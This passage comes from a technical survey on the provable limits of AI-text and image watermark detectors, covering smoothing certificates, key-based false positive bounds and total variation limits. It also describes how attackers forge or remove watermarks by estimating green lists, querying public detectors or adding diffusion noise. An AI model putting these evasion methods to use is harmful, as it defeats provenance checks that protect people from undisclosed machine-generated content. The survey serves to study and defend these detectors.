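The last three columns give the mean certified radius in words, counting misclassified texts as zero. The paper's table mislabels the film review and spam datasets, as a comparison with another of its tables shows. Much of the improvement on spam comes from deleting more words. When the researchers raised the minimum deletion rate of plain AdaptDel from 90% to 95%, its mean radius on spam rose from 6.25 to 11.58, with almost no loss of accuracy.

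Neither paper tested a detector of AI-generated text. The spam results are encouraging for trace detectors, but spam can be recognizable from a few words, while the evidence that a machine wrote a text may be spread thinly over the whole text. For this reason, deletion would work poorly with the green-list watermark. Deleting 90% of a 200-token text leaves about 20 tokens, and at least 19 of them would have to be green to exceed a threshold of 4.

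### Smoothing a watermark detector for language models

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested text generated by GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B in *A Certified Robust Watermark For Large Language Models*. Their neural detector represents each word as a vector. To smooth the detector, they add Gaussian noise to the vectors and shuffle the words within groups. The resulting guarantee holds within two limits, one on how far an attacker moves the vectors, measured by the ℓ2 norm, and one on how far the words move from their positions.

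About 80% of the certified radii for the vectors were larger than 20. That figure combines watermarked and human texts, so it gives neither a CFNR nor a CFPR. When the texts were unaltered, the detector found 99.4% of the watermarked texts from LLaMA-7B and flagged 0.8% of the human ones.

Feng and colleagues estimate that a radius of 20 corresponds to about 44 random word replacements on average. An attacker can reach that radius with fewer replacements by choosing words whose vectors are far from the originals. Most pairs of words are at most 4 apart, and 25 replacements at a distance of 4 are enough.

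Insertions are a bigger problem. If someone inserts a word at the start of a 200-word text and the last word drops off, all the remaining words move by one place. Counted as replacements, the insertion changes nearly every vector, and the total change has a norm of about 45. Counted as movement, it adds up to 398 places, but the method can certify at most 200. A radius of 20 therefore doesn't guarantee that the watermark survives even one inserted word. *CERT-ED* makes the same criticism of Text-CRS, another method that smooths word vectors and positions.

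The theorem also states that its guarantee holds when an attacker uses up both limits at once. But the proof for each kind of noise supports its limit only if the attacker doesn't use the other limit, because a combined attack can do more damage.

### A false positive bound over random keys

A secret key allows a guarantee with no limit on edits at all. Choose any text *y*, however strange, and then draw the key *k* at random. The guarantee is

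$$\Pr_{k}\left[\text{the detector with key } k \text{ flags } y\right] \le \alpha \quad \text{for every fixed text } y$$

*Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) and *Universally Optimal Watermarking Schemes for LLMs* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2024) define the false positive rate as the maximum over all sources of text that are independent of the key. He, Liu and colleagues justify this by noting that people can write texts with any structure. The coin-flip calculation for image watermarks rests on the same idea.

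Suppose a text has 200 tokens, all different. Under the green-list watermark, each is green with probability one half, and the chance that at least 129 are green is about 1 in 40,000. The chance is the same whether the text is a legal contract, a medieval poem or an essay by someone still learning English. Zhao and colleagues tested the detector on essays by non-native speakers from the collection that older trace detectors had often flagged, and the scores were well below 6. The *SoK* survey by Zhao and colleagues notes that trace detectors can't have this guarantee. They draw no key, so a human text that happens to look machine-made gets flagged every time.

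Repetition weakens the bound. If the text consists of 50 different tokens used four times each, the chance of a false positive rises to 1.6%, because each token's colour now counts four times. A text that repeats the word "goal" 200 times is entirely green or entirely red, so the chance is 50%. The invisible characters that misled trace detectors in earlier tests would have a similar effect. If someone inserts the same invisible token 200 times into a human text with 100 green tokens out of 200, the detector flags it whenever that token is green.

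The theorem of Zhao and colleagues allows for repetition, but its constants are too large for short texts. For 200 different tokens and α = 1%, it requires a threshold of about 45, while a text made up entirely of green tokens scores only 14.1. Their alternative detector, which counts each distinct token once, is more practical. With a threshold of 4, the chance of a false positive is a few in 100,000 at most, however often tokens repeat. But this detector caught fewer paraphrased texts, with the share falling from 78.3% to 67.9% for LLaMA-13B on OpenGen.

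*LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2025) avoids the problem by giving every position in the text its own random lists. Each token counts as +1 or −1, and the detector flags a text of N tokens if the average is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{N}}$$

For N = 200 and α = 0.1%, the detection threshold is 0.263, which requires at least 127 positive tokens. If someone inserts a word at the start, the detector compares every later token with the wrong lists, unless it also tries shifted positions.

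Every additional list or key a detector tries adds a chance of a false positive. If a provider gives each of 1,000 users a separate key and checks a text of 200 different tokens against all of them, the chance of at least one false match rises from 0.0025% for one key to about 2.5%. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) proposes reserving some of the tokens for detecting whether the text has a watermark, which gives a bound on the false positive rate that doesn't grow with the number of keys.

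### One key for millions of texts

As with image watermarks, the bound holds on average over random draws of the key and can fail for the key a provider actually uses. *AutoMark* (2026) gives an extreme example in which the key divides the vocabulary into 100 classes and the detector flags a text if its last token is in the first class. If that class happens to contain the full stop, the detector flags most human writing.

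The green-list watermark has a milder version of this problem. Suppose six common tokens, such as "the" and the comma, make up 50 of the 200 tokens in every text. All six are green with probability 1 in 64. In that case, if the other 150 tokens are green independently with probability one half, the detector flags about 28% of human texts at a threshold of 4.

*AutoMark* therefore adds the requirement that, for every source of text, the probability of drawing a key whose false positive rate exceeds α is at most β, for example 5%. A provider can also test a new key on ordinary writing and replace it if the detector flags too much of that writing, but this covers only the kinds of writing tested.

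### When the text depends on the key

The guarantee requires that the text be independent of the key. A forger who knows the green list can write a text with 129 green tokens, which the detector will always flag. Partial knowledge of the list is enough for longer texts. If the forger guesses well enough that 60% of the tokens are green, the expected score is 0.2√*n*, which is 2.8 for 200 tokens and 6.3 for 1,000.

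Attackers can learn about the green list from the model's output, because green tokens appear more often there than in human text. Zhao and colleagues collected 0.7 million tokens from a watermarked LLaMA-13B and compared each token's frequency with its frequency in human text. They replaced the tokens they believed to be green with red synonyms. This lowered the detector's AUROC from 1.000 to between 0.929 and 0.940 when the comparison text was similar or general web text, and hardly at all when it was a small set of student essays. Making the replacements with the true list lowered the AUROC to 0.841. The replacements also made the text much less natural. The experiment tested watermark removal rather than forgery, but a forger can use the same estimated list.

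A public detector lets an attacker learn the key faster. If it shows the score, the attacker can swap one word at a time and see from the change in score whether the new word is green. If it gives only a verdict, the attacker can do the same with a text right at the threshold. The European code allows restrictions on access to text detectors, and these also make the key harder to learn.

People can break the independence unintentionally by quoting watermarked text. Suppose a journalist's 200-token article quotes 120 tokens of watermarked text, 90 of which are green. If half of the other 80 tokens are green by chance, the article has 130 green tokens and the detector flags it.

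Changing the lists from time to time limits how much an attacker can learn. *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (2026) describes another defence, in which the generator picks one of K keys at random for each text and the detector accepts a text only if exactly one key matches. For a forger who can't tell which samples belong to which key, the chance of success per attempt is at most

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^{K-1}$$

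This assumes that forged text is equally likely to match each key and that the matches are independent. Even then, the bound is 50% for two keys and never falls below 37%, so a forger who can make several attempts may well succeed.

### Secrecy or a limit on edits

A limit on edits and a secret key protect the same human text in different situations. In the 200-token example, an attacker with the full green list needs 29 substitutions to make the detector flag a text with 100 green tokens. An attacker who knows nothing about the list can rewrite the whole text, and if the new tokens are all different, the chance of a false positive is 1 in 40,000. The edit guarantee holds even if the key leaks, but it covers only a limited number of edits. The key guarantee covers any number of edits, but a leak can invalidate it for every text at once, and the provider may not notice.

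*Global Sketch-Based Watermarking for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) bounds both the false positive rate over a random key and how far a given number of edits can move the statistic behind the score.

Keeping the key secret gives no comparable protection against false negatives, because someone can remove a watermark without the key. If someone rewrites a watermarked text in wording that is independent of the green list, the false positive bound applies to the new version too, so the detector will almost certainly not flag it.

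## Error that no detector can avoid

A certified error rate is an upper bound on how often one detector errs. But if an attacker can turn a watermarked image and an unwatermarked one into the same file, every detector will misclassify one of the two. Such overlaps give a lower bound on error for every possible detector, while a successful attack gives one only for the detector it defeats.

### An image and its watermarked copy

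Suppose an image and its watermarked copy are an ℓ2 distance *d* apart, and the attacker can make any change smaller than R. If R exceeds *d*/2, the attacker can turn either version into the image halfway between them, in which each brightness value is the average of the two. If a detector flags the halfway image, it makes a false positive when the attacker started from the original, and if it doesn't, it makes a false negative when the attacker started from the watermarked copy.

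Each such pair therefore adds at least one error to the worst-case counts, and over a test set made up of these pairs

$$\text{worst-case false negative rate} + \text{worst-case false positive rate} \ge 1$$

Deciding at random doesn't help. A detector that flags the halfway image 70% of the time is wrong 70% of the time for the original and 30% of the time for the copy.

This is a special case of a theorem in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) that covers any two classes of items. Suppose each class has *k* items, and M is the largest number of pairs that can be formed by matching items from different classes that are less than 2R apart, using each item at most once. The two worst-case rates then add up to at least M/*k*. The theorem also shows that some classifier achieves the lowest possible error. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial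 Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends such bounds to more than two classes and to other measures of error.

The HiDDeN watermarks discussed earlier have a norm of about 5, so the bound applies to them once R exceeds 2.5. Certified rates can't be lower than worst-case rates, so the CFNR and CFPR would also add up to at least 1 on a test set of originals and their copies. The certificates of Jiang and colleagues stop at R = 0.32, about an eighth of the 2.5 threshold, so they don't contradict the bound.

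Their test set would allow low certified rates even at a much larger R, because its unwatermarked images are photographs unrelated to the watermarked ones. If the brightness values of two unrelated images typically differ by 0.3, the images are about 67 apart, and the bound is zero until R exceeds 33. For R between 2.5 and 33, a detector could have low error rates on this test set and still fail on the originals, which are not in the test set.

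Bhagoji and colleagues compared their lower bound on error with the error of trained classifiers, using 2,000 images from each of two classes in three datasets. For perturbations above a certain size, the classifiers made more errors than the bound requires. On CIFAR-10, training against attacks stopped working at a norm of 1.5, but the bound doesn't force a classifier to guess until the norm is much larger. The training method mostly limited these classifiers, rather than overlap between the classes.

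A watermark provider can get around the paired-image bound by accepting false positives on the originals. The unwatermarked version of a generated picture usually stays with the provider, and flagging it would do little harm because an AI did make it. This doesn't work if the original is a real photograph, such as a holiday picture that an editing service lightly retouches and watermarks, because a false positive would then label the real photograph as generated. The provider could also strengthen the watermark, which increases *d* but makes the watermark easier to see.

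### Total variation distance

Detectors can also face unavoidable errors when nobody attacks them. If people and models sometimes produce the same text, a detector that sees only the text can't always tell who wrote it. Total variation distance measures how much two sources differ. It is the largest possible difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to the same set of items:

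$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A)-Q(A)| = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

The distance is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same item. In this invented example, every essay has one of three styles, and the detector can see only the style:

| Style | Human writers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 20% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 40% |
| Unusual | 30% | 10% |

The differences are 30, 10 and 20 percentage points. Half their sum is 30, so the distance is 0.3.

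Any detector flags some set A of items. Its false positive rate is the probability that a human-written item is in A, and its false negative rate is 1 minus the probability that a generated item is in A. The second probability can exceed the first by at most the total variation distance, so

$$\text{false negative rate} + \text{false positive rate} \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}$$

In the example, the best detector flags only the plain essays. It has a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 50%, which add up to exactly 1 − 0.3.

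Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, apply this inequality to text detectors. To catch 90% of generated texts with a false positive rate of 1%, a detector needs a distance of at least 0.89. They also derive a limit on the AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

At a distance of 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68.

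Nobody knows the distance between human and generated text. Sadasivan and colleagues expect it to shrink as models improve, and tested this with four sizes of GPT-2. They divided the vocabulary into five groups, replaced each token with its group, and estimated the distance between web text and each model's output. The estimated distance was smaller for the larger models. But merging tokens hides differences, so the distance between the actual texts may be much larger and may not shrink at the same rate.

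The bound also applies only to a detector that sees one text at a time. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that the distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of texts from the same source grows. In the invented example, a detector could judge 20 essays together and flag the whole set if at least seven are plain. If the essays are independent, its false positive rate is 8.7% and its false negative rate is 5.8%, and their sum falls from 70% to about 14%. A platform can judge posts together in this way when an account posts often, provided the account doesn't mix human and generated posts.

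A provider can also increase the distance by adding a watermark, but paraphrasing can reduce it again. When Sadasivan and colleagues had another model paraphrase watermarked passages of about 300 tokens several times, the share detected at a false positive rate of 1% fell from 99.3% to 9.7%.

### The limit that remains with a secret key

Some watermarks leave the probability of every text unchanged, so a reader without the key can't detect them. The detector has the key and looks for a link between it and the text. *Fundamental Trade-Offs in Multi-Bit Watermarking of Stochastic Processes* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the lowest false negative rate such a watermark can have.

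They require the false positive bound over random keys described earlier, so for any fixed text *x*, at most a share α of the keys can lead to a flag. The model produces *x* with some probability Q(*x*), but the probability that it produces *x* with a key that leads to a flag is at most α. If Q(*x*) is larger than α, the detector must miss the rest. Adding up over all texts gives

$$\text{false negative rate} \ge \sum_x \max\left(Q(x)-\alpha,\ 0\right)$$

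If the model gives one of 20 equally likely answers to a question and α = 1%, the detector misses at least 20 × (5% − 1%) = 80% of the answers. If the model always gives the same answer, the detector misses at least 99%. If there are 100 or more equally likely answers, the lower bound is zero.

A watermark that also identifies one of *m* users has to divide α among them, so α/*m* replaces α in the formula. With 1,000 users, the detector would miss or misattribute at least 99.98% of responses to the question with 20 possible answers.

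Using longer texts is an easy way to lower the bound. An essay has so many possible wordings that each one has a tiny probability, which makes the bound practically zero. For short answers, the provider can let the watermark change how often the model gives each answer. A change with a total variation distance of 0.1 lowers the bound by at most 10 percentage points. Neither remedy deals with attackers, because the formula applies only to unaltered text.

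### Adding noise and removing it

An attacker can create an overlap between watermarked and unwatermarked images by adding random noise to both. The noise ruins the picture, so the attacker runs it through a diffusion model, which is trained to remove noise. In *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) prove a lower bound on the errors of every detector after this attack.

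The attack first turns an image *x* into

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,\varepsilon$$

where ε is noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every brightness value. The number ᾱ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller ᾱ means more noise. The proof has four steps:

1. Take an image and its watermarked copy at distance *d*. Their noisy versions form two clouds whose centres are √ᾱ·*d* apart, and each cloud has a standard deviation of √(1−ᾱ) in every direction. Let *s* be the distance between the centres in standard deviations.
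2. The best way to tell the clouds apart is to draw a boundary halfway between the centres. A share Φ(−*s*/2) of each cloud lies on the wrong side, so the two error rates add up to at least 2Φ(−*s*/2).
3. For two whole collections of images, use the Wasserstein distance W, which is the smallest average distance over all ways of pairing the watermarked images with the unwatermarked ones. The overlap falls more and more slowly as the distance grows, so the average overlap is at least as large as the overlap at the average distance.
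4. Removing the noise can't make detection easier than the best possible detection on noisy images. If a detector worked better on the cleaned images, one could apply the same cleaning to the noisy images first and get an equally good detector for them.

Written with the error function erf, the result is

$$\text{false negative rate} + \text{false positive rate} \ge 1-\operatorname{erf}\left(\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\;W}{2\sqrt{2(1-\bar\alpha)}}\right)$$

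With ᾱ = 0.9, two images at distance 1 have clouds whose centres are three standard deviations apart. At W = 1, 6.7% of each cloud is on the wrong side of the boundary, so the error rates add up to at least 0.13. At W = 0.5, the centres are 1.5 standard deviations apart, 22.7% of each cloud is on the wrong side, and the error rates add up to at least 0.45.

Real watermarks are much larger. Saberi and colleagues measured the average distance between images and their watermarked copies for six methods. The smallest was 4.19, for RivaGAN, compared with 17.4 for StegaStamp and 117.58, the largest, for TreeRing. TreeRing hides its pattern in the noise from which a diffusion model starts, so it produces a different picture. At ᾱ = 0.9, the bound for even the smallest distance, 4.19, is below one in a billion.

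A stronger attack gives a larger bound. The table uses the noise schedule from the paper's graph of the bound, assumes 1,000 diffusion steps, and treats the measured distance as W. The attack strength *t* is the share of those steps that the attack uses. The last three columns are measured results for existing detectors, which Saberi and colleagues obtained with a diffusion model from earlier work by other researchers:

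| *t* | ᾱ | Lower bound for RivaGAN | AUROC, RivaGAN | AUROC, StegaStamp | AUROC, TreeRing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.87 | almost 0 | 0.655 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.2% | 0.623 | 0.966 | 0.976 |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 4.6% | 0.579 | 0.781 | 0.928 |

RivaGAN's detector did little better than guessing even at *t* = 0.1, where the theorem would allow a nearly perfect detector. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this detector fails, but the theorem doesn't rule out a much better one. The true W could be smaller than the measured distance, because another pairing of the images might bring them closer together, and the bound on error would then be higher.

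A defender can weaken the bound by using a larger watermark, but this doesn't make the detector robust. Saberi and colleagues trained a separate classifier on 7,500 images with the TreeRing watermark and 7,500 without it, then looked for changes that made this classifier misclassify images. The same changes worked against the real detector, lowering its AUROC to 0.14 when each brightness value changed by at most 2/255. On their 256-by-256-pixel images, such a change has a norm of at most 3.5, while the paired-image bound for TreeRing applies only when R exceeds 59.

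The theorem also assumes that the attacker treats watermarked and unwatermarked images alike. In practice, few people add noise to their own photographs and remove it again. If adding and removing noise leaves recognizable traces, a detector could flag every image that has them. It would catch the attacked watermarked images, and its only false positives would be real photographs processed with the same kind of software.

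### Why smoothing and the noise attack can both work

Randomized smoothing also adds Gaussian noise and depends on the overlap between two clouds. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, prove a version of the noise bound for a single image that makes the connection exact. If the watermark changes the image by a norm of at most Δ and the attacker adds noise with standard deviation σ, then for every detector

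$$\text{false negative rate} \ge \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\text{false positive rate}) - \frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

This is the smoothing formula, which limits how much an attacker's small perturbation can change the share of noisy copies that pass. Here the watermark replaces the perturbation, so the formula limits how much the watermark can change the share of noisy copies that the detector flags. If the watermark shifts the noisy copies by one standard deviation of the noise, a detector with a 1% false positive rate misses at least about 91% of the attacked watermarked images.

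Jiang and colleagues use smoothing noise with σ = 0.1. At that level, a perturbation of norm 0.1 shifts the distribution of noisy images by one standard deviation, while a HiDDeN watermark of norm 5 shifts it by 50. The noise can therefore mask an attacker's perturbation and leave the watermark readable.

To hide the watermark, the attacker needs far more noise. At ᾱ = 0.9, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 in every brightness value. For a 128-by-128-pixel image, its norm is about 70, roughly 220 times the largest R that Jiang and colleagues can certify. This still isn't enough to hide a watermark of norm 5, because bringing its two clouds within three standard deviations of each other would take noise with a standard deviation of about 1.7 per value, more than the whole range from black to white.

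The diffusion model removes most of the noise, but the result is still far from the watermarked image. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the image quality that Saberi and colleagues report for RivaGAN corresponds to a change with a norm of about 14 at *t* = 0.1 and 29 at *t* = 0.3. A certificate for changes with a norm below 0.32 covers none of these attacked images, so it remains valid even if the attack always succeeds.

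Zhao and colleagues describe their attack as provably effective against every watermark that changes the image by a limited ℓ2 distance. This is true if the attacker can add as much noise as the formula requires, but the diffusion model must then invent much of the picture. In their tests, attacks of this kind removed more than 99% of the watermarks for three of four methods, at noise levels between 0.10 and 0.57. For a watermark of norm 5, the formula gives a bound close to zero at all of these levels, so the evidence that the attacks work again comes from the experiments.

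An attacker can also add the noise to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image, instead of to the brightness values. Δ in the formula is then the distance by which the watermark moves the embedding. If the watermark barely moves the embedding, it is easier to remove. Zhao and colleagues suggest that defenders use semantic watermarks such as TreeRing, which change the picture's content and so don't keep Δ small.

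### The writer closest to the model

The total variation bound for text treats all human writers as a single source. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) treats each student as a separate source, because a university usually judges an essay without knowing how its author normally writes. In this analysis, nobody alters any text, and the worst case is the student whose writing is most like the model's.

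Suppose a university requires that no student face a false positive rate above 1%, and the student closest to the model is at a total variation distance of 0.05 from it. The detector can flag the model's essays at most five percentage points more often than that student's. Therefore

$$\text{share of generated essays caught} \le 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06$$

Any detector has a false negative rate of at least 94%. One student is enough to cause this, because the 1% limit on the false positive rate applies to everyone.

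If the university limits only the average false positive rate, the unavoidable error depends on how many students write like the model. In another of Garland's examples, 10% of students are within 0.05 of the model and the detector catches 80% of generated essays. Each of these students then faces a false positive rate of at least 75%. Even if the detector flags no other students, the average is at least 7.5%, or 750 false accusations per 10,000 honest essays.

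Garland calls these numbers illustrative because nobody has measured the distances. The paper cites early detectors' high false positive rates on essays by non-native speakers as evidence of a large overlap. But a poor detector can flag essays that a better one would recognize as human, so those rates don't establish how close the essays were to a model's output.

A distance of 0.05 also seems very small for a whole essay by one student. Small habits of wording and punctuation add up over hundreds of words, so a detector that knew the student well could probably do much better than the bound suggests. The university's problem is that it has to judge many students it doesn't know. Another of Garland's results addresses this by pooling the essays of a group, such as all students who write in a second language:

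$$\text{average false positive rate of the group} \ge \text{share caught} - \mathrm{TV}(\text{pooled essays},\ \text{model})$$

The pooled essays can be closer to the model's output than any one student's essays, because the habits of different students partly cancel out. If no student may face a false positive rate above 1%, the group's average rate can't exceed 1% either. When the distance between the pooled essays and the model's output is 0.05, the detector then catches at most 6% of generated essays, even if each student's own essays are much further than 0.05 from the model's output.

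The bound on false positives requires an upper limit on the pooled distance, which is difficult to estimate. A university could train a classifier to tell the group's essays from the model's, but this would give only a lower limit. If the classifier is right 70% of the time on equal numbers of each, the distance is at least 2 × 0.7 − 1, or 0.4, and a better classifier might reveal a larger distance. Garland therefore recommends running the detector on essays known to be human-written and measuring the false positive rate separately for each group and type of assignment.

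These bounds apply only to a detector that judges a single text and has no other evidence. A university can avoid them by asking for drafts, comparing an essay with the student's earlier work or holding an oral exam. A watermark with a secret key also avoids them, if the model's provider uses one.
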